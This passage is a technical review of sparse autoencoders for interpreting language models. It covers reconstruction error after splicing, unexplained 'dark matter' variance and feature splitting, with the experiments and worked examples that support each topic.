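- a random vector at the same angle to x as x̂, either as long as x or as long as x̂;
- x itself, shortened or lengthened to match x̂;
- x̂, rescaled to the length of x.

The reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, depending on the layer. The rise in cross-entropy was also two to four times as large. The whole distribution across tokens had shifted, so a few extreme tokens could not explain the higher average.

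Two of the other replacements showed that the damage came from the reconstruction's direction, not from shrinkage. Giving the original activation the reconstruction's length did almost no harm, and correcting the reconstruction's length made its damage slightly worse.

Another possibility was that the autoencoder's errors on successive tokens resemble one another and build up, while random errors cancel out. Gurnee tested this by altering only the 32nd token of each sequence. The reconstruction still did more than twice the damage of the random vector on that token and, at all but one layer, on the next. He also took several individual tokens at layer 6 and compared the effect of each one's reconstruction with the effects of 500 random vectors. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and others did far more.

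He found no obvious type of token that caused the worst failures, and the size of the gap had almost no correlation with token frequency. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers, so something about certain contexts made them hard to reconstruct.

Gurnee then repeated the basic comparison with autoencoders that another group had trained on GPT-2 small's attention layers. The reconstruction did 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as the random vector, and the reconstruction's length explained more of the difference than before. He had expected a smaller effect, since changing one layer's output alters much less of the model than replacing the whole residual stream.

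#### Whether random errors are a fair comparison

Gurnee's first hypothesis was that the result might not reflect any special fault in the autoencoders. For a small error e, the KL divergence is approximately ½ eᵀHe, where H is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction. A random error spreads evenly over all directions, including those that the model ignores. Gurnee imagined activations in 1,000 dimensions of which the model uses only 500. If the model is equally sensitive to all 500, half of a random error's squared length has no effect, so the error raises the KL divergence half as much as an equally large error confined to the directions in use. A factor of 4.5 would require the model to ignore about 78% of the dimensions. This could explain the result, but squared error would still be a poor guide to how much an error changes the model's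 predictions.

One reply took the result as tentative evidence for sparse autoencoders. The commenter argued that if later layers respond to the strength of particular features and ignore small values as noise, a random error will barely affect them, because it is almost at right angles to every feature direction. An error in the strength of a few real features would affect them more, so autoencoders that had learned the right directions but the wrong strengths would do more damage than random noise. The commenter proposed testing this by changing the latent activations slightly, without changing how many are active, and checking whether that also does more damage than random noise. Gurnee found the argument sensible but thought the truth was more complicated, because the argument seemed to predict that reconstructions would always be among the worst cases, and many were not.

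Others suggested that autoencoders leave some features out. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. The L1 penalty discourages representing features that are active on many tokens or that tend to occur in groups. GPT-2 small, for instance, encodes a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so accurately reconstructing position alone could take 20 active latents. Losing a few features completely may harm a model's performance more than slight noise in all of them.

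Another objection was that some of the differences KL divergence detects might be noise that nobody needs to explain, whereas a lower probability for the correct token is a good sign that something important is missing. Gurnee answered that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned low probability, and that a random baseline helps show how much noise to expect.

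Logan Riggs, a co-author of the September 2023 paper, reported a partial replication on the MLP and attention outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. He matched random errors to the autoencoders' errors by angle instead of distance. In the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, random errors caused a very large KL divergence, unlike in Gurnee's experiment. Riggs thought both results were correct because this layer was unusually fragile and his errors were larger. He suggested that autoencoders might do better than random noise when errors are large and worse when they are small. He had not yet tested the residual stream, where Gurnee had found the main effect, so his results neither confirmed nor contradicted that effect.

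The finding that the errors are systematic agrees with *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation. Gurnee warned that reducing the squared error might not make the reconstructions more faithful. Before Gurnee's experiment, it was reasonable to assume that larger dictionaries and lower squared error would gradually solve the problem.

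### Loss as pretraining compute

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expressed the increase in loss in terms of training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably with more training compute, so one can estimate how much an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. With their autoencoder of 16 million latents spliced into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

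This measure is much stricter than loss recovered. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training computation. Training with a tenth of the computation then multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or 1.12, which would raise a loss of 2 to 2.24. If L_zero is 13, an autoencoder that raises the loss by this much has recovered 98% of the loss, but the spliced model is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Further improvements in loss take more computation as models get better, so the same rise in nats sets a strong model back further than a weak one.

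In a later forum discussion, one participant estimated that most autoencoders on the residual stream would score between 1% and 10% on this measure, and knew of no result better than OpenAI's 10%. He had to extrapolate from published scaling curves and found most papers' figures hard to convert. Others agreed that zeroing the residual stream gives misleadingly high percentages, but pointed out that good scaling curves are hard to obtain for a given model. A low loss also doesn't guarantee interpretable features, since the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly but are hard to interpret.

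OpenAI's figure is nevertheless the clearest early measurement of how much performance a leading model loses when reconstructions replace its activations, and the team that reported it was promoting sparse autoencoders.

### Training on the model's output

If squared error is a poor guide to damage, one can train on the damage itself, an approach now called end-to-end training. Cunningham and colleagues had proposed this in September 2023, with KL divergence replacing the reconstruction loss.

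At each training step, the reconstruction replaces the activation as input to the later layers. The loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those made with the reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty. Gradients flow back through the later layers but update only the autoencoder. Because the number of active latents is limited, training favours those that affect the model's predictions over those that only account for a large part of the activation's length. This addresses the mismatch that Gurnee measured.

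Training a sparse autoencoder to match the language model's output takes more compute than ordinary training, because every step requires a forward and backward pass through the rest of the model rather than only a stored set of activations. Matching the output is also a weaker constraint than matching the activation. Very different activations can lead to the same predictions, so the autoencoder might make the later layers compute in a way that the intact model never does, and its latents would then describe the wrong computation. One safeguard is to also penalise differences between the later layers' activations and those of the intact model. A low loss after splicing is weaker evidence that the latents match the model's own features than it would be for an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations, because this autoencoder is trained to reduce that loss.

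### Results in 2026

Researchers still compare new designs by the model's loss after splicing. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that its design raises GPT-2 small's loss less than earlier designs do, at every dictionary size tested and on two text datasets.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rise in nats for nine models, which makes it possible to compare the spliced models with intact ones:

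| Model | Loss of intact model | Rise after splicing | Loss of spliced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 4.038 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 4.716 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.112 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 2.814 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 2.625 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 3.196 |
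| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.965 |

Most of these rises in loss are well below the early ones. GPT-2's loss rises by 0.08 nats, compared with up to 0.3 with Bloom's autoencoders, and Pythia-70M's rises by 0.18, compared with 0.47 in September 2023. The rise also depends on the layer, the text and the number of active latents, and these comparisons don't control for them.

Even a fraction of a nat of added loss can cancel the benefit of a much larger model. When reconstructions replace its activations, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the intact Pythia-1.4B, a model about a fifth of its size. The effect is smaller for Gemma-2-9B, which loses about a third of its advantage over Gemma-2-2B.

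The same paper tests a variant that routes the activations' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, around the autoencoder and adds it back afterwards. This reduced the rise in loss by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by at most 11% for every other model. For Pythia-6.9B, it just brought the spliced model's loss below that of the intact Pythia-1.4B, at 3.180.

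## Unexplained reconstruction error, called dark matter

Splicing in measures how much a reconstruction harms the model's predictions, but it doesn't reveal what the reconstruction left out. To study that, researchers look at the error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction:

e = x − x̂

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation was (−3, 4.5) and the reconstruction was (−3.24, 4.32), so the error vector is (0.24, 0.18), with a length of 0.3. An error's effect on the predictions depends on its direction as well as its length. If the later layers used only the first coordinate, an error of (0, 3) would change nothing, while an error of (0.3, 0), a tenth as long, would alter the predictions.

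### The share of variance explained

The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over many tokens. The variance explained is 1 − FVU. An autoencoder that returned the mean for every token would explain 0% of the variance, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would explain 100%.

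In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders could work on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Each of their three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing from the reconstructions. Other autoencoders explain much more of the variance. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports 86.4% for a three-billion-parameter model, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports 99.96% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

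These percentages are not comparable, because some models produce massive activations: extremely large values in a few dimensions, at a few token positions. They can place nearly all the variance along the first principal component. If w is that component's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × FVU₁ + (1 − w) × FVU_rest

where FVU₁ is the unexplained fraction along the first component and FVU_rest is the unexplained fraction in all other directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999 and FVU₁ is close to zero. FVU_rest is 0.33, but its weight is only about 0.0011, so the total is about 0.0004. The autoencoder gets its score of 99.96% by reproducing one direction and misses a third of the variance in the others.

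| Source | Language model | Latents | Active per token | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | Under 300 | At least 65% | Not given |
| Claflin | OpenLLaMA-3B | 50,000 | 1,024 | 86.4% | Not given |
| *Massive Activations* | GPT-2 | 3,072 | 64 | 99.6% | 86% |
| *Massive Activations* | Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 64 | 99.96% | 67% |

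Across the models in *Massive Activations*, standard autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. This helps explain Qwen's rise in loss after splicing, which would be large if the error were really only 0.04% of what the activations contain. The distortion is milder in some published dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained fraction outside the first component is about 2.1 times the total unexplained fraction.

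### Reports that came before the name

Sparse autoencoders have always had some reconstruction error, so the first report of this defect is the first statement that the error means something is missing. Cunningham and colleagues said so on 15 September 2023, citing their reconstruction loss and the rise in perplexity. They also had reason to expect that a larger dictionary would explain more of the model, because large dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately than small ones and their latents were about equally interpretable.

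*Sparse Feature Circuits* (March 2024), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, includes the reconstruction error in its circuits, the chains of components that produce a particular behaviour. It traces the latents behind behaviours such as subject–verb agreement. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions alone would have meant explaining a worse model than the original. The paper therefore adds the error back, which restores the original activation exactly because x = x̂ + e. Its circuits contain error nodes alongside the nodes for latents. An error node accounts for everything the latents at that point miss, but it has no interpretation, so any explanation that depends on it is incomplete.

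In June 2024, Gao and colleagues found evidence that larger dictionaries might never remove the error. They fitted a curve to the squared error of autoencoders with different numbers of latents, n, and the best fit had the form

error = A n^(−α) + c

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the constant c does not. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain a component with denser structure than sparse features have, such as Gaussian noise. Nobody had yet called the error dark matter, but researchers now had a published reason to treat it as a limit of the method and not just as something larger dictionaries would reduce.

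### Two meanings of "dark matter"

The phrase "dark matter" seems to have entered the field in July 2024, in a note by Chris Olah of Anthropic titled "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?". Olah explained which of the astronomers' meanings he had in mind and why he found the analogy helpful, which suggests that his readers did not already know the term. He was writing about features too rare for a sparse autoencoder to extract.

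Olah's argument started from an autoencoder that had found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. That suggested at least 100 times as many features, or over a billion. Models might also have features for memorised passages, and there would be many of these, each active extremely rarely. Olah thought that features below some frequency might be impossible to find without a far more efficient method, and that they could be the vast majority.

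The estimate depends on each known place having its own feature. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, type of business and parts of its name. The number of features would then grow much more slowly than the number of facts.

In October 2024, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs (listed as Logan Smith) and Max Tegmark, used "dark matter" to mean the unexplained variance in activations, whatever its cause. This variance can be measured from the error vector, whereas the hidden features that Olah called dark matter can only be inferred.

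Rare features may account for some of the unexplained variance, but it is hard to tell how much from their number. If a missing feature makes up a tenth of the variance on tokens where it is active, and is active on one token in 100 million, it contributes about one billionth of the total variance. One such feature would be undetectable in the FVU, but 100 million of them would account for a tenth of the total variance.

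Later authors have blurred the distinction. Claflin uses "dark matter" to mean neural computation that remains unexplained after circuit analysis and cites Olah for this usage, although Olah's note is about features too rare to find.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and his co-authors asked whether the error has any structure. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions. They ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the predictions on the rest.

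One regression predicted the squared length of the error vector, and another predicted the vector itself:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

e ≈ Bx + constant

Here a is a learned vector and B is a learned matrix. Predictions were scored by R², the share of the variation in the target that they explain. For squared length, R² was between 86% and 95%, depending on the autoencoder. For the error vector, it was between 30% and 72%, summarised in the abstract as about half.

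The error is by definition a function of the activation, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could always compute it, but it was surprising that a linear one did so well. Except in the first few layers, the token's identity, the number of active latents, the model's loss and the activation's length were all much worse predictors of the error's length. Shrinkage didn't explain the result either. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the regression had only been correcting this, the cosine similarity between Bx and x would have been near 1, whereas it was actually about 0.5.

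A short calculation shows why missing features would make the error's length predictable. Suppose the error consists of features the autoencoder has not learned, all at right angles to one another and to the learned ones, and each feature yᵢ always has the same strength sᵢ when it is active. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active missing features. If a is the sum of the vectors sᵢyᵢ over all the missing features, the dot product a·x equals the same sum. With two missing features active at strengths 2 and 3, the squared length and a·x are both 4 + 9 = 13. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate.

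The researchers also compared autoencoders of different sizes with about 60 active latents each. They could predict a larger autoencoder's error on each token well by multiplying a smaller one's error by a single constant, though the predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. Larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did, so researchers can estimate which tokens a larger autoencoder will reconstruct poorly before they train it.

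### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues called Bx, the predictable part of the error vector, the linear error, and e − Bx, the remainder, the nonlinear error. One version of the paper swaps the two formulas. As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size, both on average and on individual tokens. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the nonlinear error.

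To explain this, they divided the error into three parts:

e = missing features + dense component + introduced error

Missing features are features that have no latent in the dictionary. The dense component is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of features, such as noise. Introduced error comes from the autoencoder itself, when a latent's direction is slightly wrong or the latent fires at the wrong strength. The researchers proposed that linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and that nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error.

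Nobody knows a model's true features, so the researchers tested the method on data they could control. They took the autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and passed them through the autoencoder again. They removed some latents to create missing features, added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts they had added at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error. However, the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without added noise. Its estimates for a real model therefore depend on the assumption that the model's features resemble the directions an autoencoder has learned.

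Three further tests supported the distinction between linear and nonlinear error:

- The squared length of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict from the activation, as one would expect if it is not a sparse sum of features.
- New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for nonlinear error and 54% for linear error. Latents from the linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable, according to automated scores for 1,000 latents from each autoencoder.
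- Adding the length of the nonlinear error to the prediction of a larger autoencoder's error reduced the unexplained variance in that prediction by up to 5%.

The differences are all in the same direction, but they are modest. An autoencoder trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of it, so this part of the error has some structure. It also harms the model's predictions, since adding each part of the error back to the spliced-in reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

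### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

If the autoencoder introduces the nonlinear error, a better autoencoder should reduce it. The encoder may be a source of the error because it has to choose latents and their strengths in a single step. The researchers kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds the most useful latent at each step and adjusts the strengths. Both methods used the same number of latents per token. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. A poor choice of latents therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, and the dictionary itself and the limit on active latents are more likely causes.

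In their second attempt, Engels and his co-authors tried to predict the error at one point in the model from autoencoder reconstructions at other points. An activation in the residual stream is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP layer, and researchers who study circuits usually have autoencoders for all of these. The method reduced nonlinear error more than gradient pursuit did, but it explained at most about 10% of the total error. It would make the error nodes in a circuit somewhat smaller but leave most of their content unexplained.

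### What the error consists of

The error might consist of features not yet learned, mistakes introduced by the autoencoder, or nonlinear representations. Gurnee's finding that reconstruction errors do more damage than random ones does not distinguish between these explanations. Engels and colleagues report that in later experiments the gap disappeared when the comparison used the direction between two randomly chosen activations instead of a random direction. The damage thus shows that the errors lie along directions the model uses, which would be true under any of the three explanations.

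#### Representations that are not linear

In the same July 2024 update from Anthropic, Olah distinguished two meanings of "not linear". A feature may need several dimensions, as the days of the week would if a model arranged them in a circle, but it can still be linear in that it adds to other features and grows in proportion to its intensity. Other representations may not add and scale in this way. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to the first kind with little change, but that the second would force the field to start over. Both kinds could cause reconstruction error, because an autoencoder has to approximate them with a few fixed directions.

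Claflin tested one form of the more serious possibility. He proposed that models encode how concepts combine as well as which concepts are present. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" implies joy, and "surprise" with "diagnosis" implies anxiety. After training an autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B, he trained a second network to predict the autoencoder's error from its latent activations. This network had a linear part, a weighted sum of those activations, and a nonlinear part based on the products of pairs of them.

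The correction reduced the error on held-out text by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. About 95% of the correction came from the linear part, so products of latents removed only about 1% of the original error. When Claflin trained the autoencoder and the correction together, the linear part reduced the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together by 51.9%.

Even the linear gain is weak evidence about the language model. A decoder already computes a weighted sum of latent activations, so adding another weighted sum of the same latents can reduce the squared error only if the decoder was not the best possible one for them. Claflin's baseline used only the 250 most active latents on each token, but the autoencoder was designed to use 1,024, so its decoder was probably a poor fit for the smaller set.

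Claflin gives more importance to the nonlinear part. He found a component in it whose effect on the model's word choice depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). He had picked that component out of 7,500 because it responded most strongly to those same two properties, so the result is weak evidence for a general second code. However, his test covers only pairs of latents that the autoencoder had found, so it could miss a circular feature or any other structure that the latents represent badly.

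#### Features not yet learned

The shrinking linear error is good evidence that small dictionaries miss some ordinary features, and larger dictionaries do contain latents for features that smaller ones lack. But the latents also depend on the random starting point of training, so autoencoders don't simply learn a fixed list of features from common to rare. *Massive Activations* cites a 2025 experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two autoencoders for Llama-3-8B, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their latents. It also cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the latents from different runs largely span the same subspaces even when the individual latents differ. A feature that seems to be missing from one dictionary may therefore be present as a combination of other latents.

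#### Error introduced by the autoencoder

The clearest case of introduced error involves the dominant first component in *Massive Activations*. A single latent pointing along that component could reconstruct it, but many autoencoders use several latents that point only partly in its direction, and their contributions in other directions have to cancel out. TopK training doesn't penalize the strength of latents, so it doesn't favor the single latent. Using several leaves fewer of the 64 active latents for everything else, and whatever doesn't cancel adds error in other directions.

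In the paper, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan routed the first component around the autoencoder. They kept the language model and the number of active latents the same, so any improvement must come from the autoencoder no longer having to reconstruct that component. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the first component fell by 33.9%. About a third of that error therefore came from making the autoencoder reconstruct the first component, and can be explained without rare features or nonlinear representations. In the other models they tested, the same change removed only 0.8% to 4.9% of the error.

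## Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries explain more of each activation, but many of their extra latents are narrower versions of latents already in a smaller dictionary, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues give the example of a latent for mathematics that splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on.

Whether feature splitting is a defect depends on what the language model represents. If the model has separate features for algebra and geometry, the larger dictionary describes it more accurately. If the model instead combines a few general features, the narrow latents result from how the autoencoder was trained.

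### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting on 4 October 2023. They compared the latents that respond to base64 (binary data written as letters, digits and a few symbols) in autoencoders of different sizes. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one base64 latent, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

The single latent in the smallest dictionary seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the next larger dictionary, three latents covered these tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent made further digits much less likely. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never directly follows a single-digit token. The third latent fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary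 text. Its pattern was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

Common words split much further. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the model's predicted probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a narrower latent for machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup". The narrower latents therefore differed in their effects on the model's predictions as well as in the texts that activated them.

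To trace how latents split, the researchers paired latents from different dictionaries and compared their activations on the tokens where at least one of the two fired. They linked the pairs whose activations were similar enough. Latents from one dictionary could both split and merge to form those of the next, so the links did not form a tree.

### An explanation from geometry

Bricken and colleagues presented splitting as a discovery about how models arrange their features. They plotted the dictionary directions from all three autoencoders on one two-dimensional map, where the latents for base64, Arabic script and other specific contexts formed tight clusters. Similar latents had small angles between their directions.

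This was surprising because the team's earlier toy models had suggested that features spread out evenly to avoid interfering with one another. The new explanation was that features with similar effects on the output lie close together. For instance, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts, all of which should predict a space followed by a capital letter and so would involve similar neuron activations.

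The researchers conjectured that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, many of them in clusters of similar features. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature in a cluster its own, so it covers the cluster with a single, less specific latent. As the dictionary grows, it represents the same features in finer detail.

If the conjecture is right, the exact number of latents matters less than one might expect, and a small dictionary usefully summarizes a large one. The conjecture would also explain why some latents in the small dictionaries fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was odd because the model had no apparent reason to use its MLP layer for this, since it could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without it. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts,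 so the single-token latent was probably a coarse combination of them.

In the paper's closing discussion, the researchers were less sure that all these narrow features were real. A model could have one feature for "the" in physics, which they called a local code, or combine a feature for "the" with a feature for physics, which they called a compositional code. Local codes are sparser, and the researchers conceded that "our L1 penalty may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity". If so, a better training method might find a more compositional set of features in the same model.

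They still thought the model probably used local codes to some extent, because local codes allow sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, each active feature adds to the scores of possible next tokens. If "the" and physics have separate features, the feature for "the" raises the score of "spacetime" by the same amount in a recipe as in a physics paper. A single feature for "the" in physics text can raise it only in the physics paper.

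The name, the first counts and the main reason to suspect a fault in the method thus all date from the same day.

### Earlier signs

Researchers had been comparing dictionaries of different sizes since December 2022, when Conjecture did so with the score it had used on artificial data, called mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For a set of G true features Fg and a dictionary with directions Dj, the measure is

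MMCS = (1/G) Σg maxj cos(Dj, Fg)

Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The closest matches to the two features have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is their average, 0.9.

For the language model, the Conjecture team compared a larger dictionary with a smaller one, which stood in for the true features. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two large enough dictionaries should each contain the true features and agree closely. A dictionary too small would learn only the most common features, or combinations of correlated ones, and would agree less well. If both were too large, the spare latents would die or duplicate others, and the dead ones would not match. The score should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size.

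It did so on artificial data, but on the language model the score never rose above about 0.4, which the team took to mean that dictionaries of different sizes often learn quite different features. They listed several possible causes, including poor training, noise and the possibility that a feature is better described by a spread of directions than by a single one, and soon suspected undertraining. In April 2023, in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, they very tentatively put the number of features in one layer of a much smaller model at between 512 and 1,024. One of these features was for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", so latents for a token in a particular context had already appeared.

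*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, posted on 16 June 2023, looked at the individual similarities behind the average and found that they fell into two groups. The post presented this as a sign that dictionaries of different sizes consistently find a particular set of features. Six days later, Robert Huben (2023), in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, examined the two groups more closely, using six dictionaries with between 256 and 8,192 latents for a 128-dimensional MLP layer. Latents in one group each had a near-perfect match in a larger dictionary. The best similarities of the other group centred on about 0.3 and had almost the same distribution as those of random vectors.

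Over 90% of the latents in the dictionary of 256 had a close match, compared with under 25% in the dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched latents still rose with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster. Huben suggested that the unmatched latents might be dead, fitting noise, or meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary, but he had no evidence favoring any of these explanations.

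These results show that dictionaries of different sizes contain different latents, but they are not reports of splitting. If a latent splits, the larger dictionary should contain several directions moderately similar to it, but Huben's unmatched latents were no more similar to anything in the larger dictionary than chance would predict. The measure was also poorly suited to finding splits because it keeps only the best match for each latent. A latent with an exact copy in the larger dictionary scores 1, even if that dictionary also contains five other latents close to it. The Conjecture team had acknowledged in December 2022 that the measure does not account for redundant copies.

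A closer precedent is in the first version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, dated 15 September 2023. One of their latents fired only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, and it mainly made "s" more likely as the next token. Other latents responded to apostrophes in contexts such as "they'll" and "won't". The researchers presented the first latent as an example of how cleanly a latent can match one property of the text. They did not check whether a smaller dictionary had one latent for all apostrophes. They had found the kind of narrow latent that splitting produces, but Anthropic was the first to report splitting.

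This version also included the smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The trade-off came from changing the penalty, not the number of latents, and the researchers thought that confirming what it suggested would take many more experiments. But it gave readers a reason, three weeks before Anthropic's paper, to doubt that there was an idealised set of features to find.

### Why sparsity rewards combinations

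In his retrospective comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that the features sparse autoencoders learn are "probably too granular" and do not necessarily reflect the way the network itself divides things up. He did not explain why there. In February 2024, Demian Till published a detailed argument on a web forum. Applied to a model that represents shapes and colours, it runs as follows:

1. The model stores "red" and "triangle" as separate features, with directions nearly at right angles.
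2. Red triangles are common, so the two features are often active together.
3. The L1 penalty is lower if one latent fires for the pair than if two latents fire.
4. The encoder can keep the latents for "red" and "triangle" off when both features are present, so that only the latent for the pair fires.
5. The dictionary has a limited number of latents, and the saving on a common pair can outweigh the cost of leaving out a rare feature.

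Training a sparse autoencoder can produce a latent for "red triangle" even though the model has no such feature. Researchers call this a composed feature. Every text that activates the latent mentions red triangles, so the latent looks interpretable and the problem is hard to detect.

The fourth premise may seem doubtful, since a red triangle is also red, but one of the replies to Till's post gave an encoder that does what he described. Let "red" be the direction (1, 0) and "triangle" the direction (0, 1), and let x₁ and x₂ be the two coordinates of the activation. With the third latent rescaled so that its dictionary direction has length one, the latents are:

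red = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

triangle = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

red triangle = ReLU(√2 (x₁ + x₂ − 1))

For something that is only red, the activation is (1, 0) and the latents are (1, 0, 0). For a red triangle, the activation is (1, 1) and the latents are (0, 0, 1.41). The third latent's dictionary direction is (0.71, 0.71), so the reconstruction is exact in both cases. The latent activations for a red triangle add up to 1.41, but they would add up to 2 if the separate latents for "red" and "triangle" had fired instead.

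The fifth premise depends on how common the features are. Suppose the dictionary has only three latents and the model also has a rare feature, "striped", which always appears alone and with strength 1. Ignoring shrinkage, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.59λ on each red triangle. Without a latent for "striped", each appearance of that feature adds 1 to the squared error but takes λ off the penalty. At λ = 0.1, replacing the "striped" latent with one for the pair therefore lowers the total loss if red triangles are more than about 15 times as common as "striped". At λ = 0.2, the threshold is only about seven times.

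A wider dictionary would have room for "striped", but also for more combinations. If some objects are bright red and only roughly triangular, for example, the extra latent may represent that mixture instead. Till expected some combinations to be common enough to displace rare features even in wide dictionaries, leaving more rare features unextracted. Lowering the L1 penalty would weaken the incentive to combine features, but too low a penalty makes the latents themselves polysemantic. He doubted that any value in between avoids both problems, because Anthropic had found splitting with a range of penalties. The TopK design has no L1 penalty but creates a similar incentive, since a latent for a pair takes up one of the k places instead of two.

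Till used this argument to explain the latents for "the". If the model has separate features for "the", mathematics and topology, a small dictionary might include a latent for "the" in mathematics because that combination is common. A larger dictionary has room for the less common "the" in topology. Latents for such combinations would form clusters even if the model's own features did not. Two latents that each mix two features equally, and have one feature in common, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, far above what is typical for random directions in 512 dimensions. Both explanations therefore predict the clusters that Bricken and colleagues found.

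### Tests and replies

Toy models soon showed that autoencoders can learn combinations of features. One reader of Till's post shared an example in which the true features were all at right angles to each other and the autoencoder learned none of them. In March 2024, a separate forum post reported composed features in toy models.

These toy models were much simpler than a language model, and the effect may depend on their size. Logan Riggs pointed out that Conjecture's artificial data had many more features and dimensions, and that some training settings had recovered the true features. The researcher he was answering found this encouraging, but wondered whether the problem would return if a few features nearly always occurred together and almost never with others. Conjecture's scores were mostly averages over all features, so they could have hidden a failure on a small group. The toy models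 show that composed features can arise, but they don't show how many of the latents in a real dictionary are composed.

Till proposed testing real models by adding a term to the training loss that penalises dictionary directions for being too similar. In the example above, the direction for "red triangle" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle", so the new term would discourage it. The penalty should do little harm to the reconstruction if the model's features are nearly at right angles to each other, but a lot if they form tight clusters, as Anthropic conjectured.

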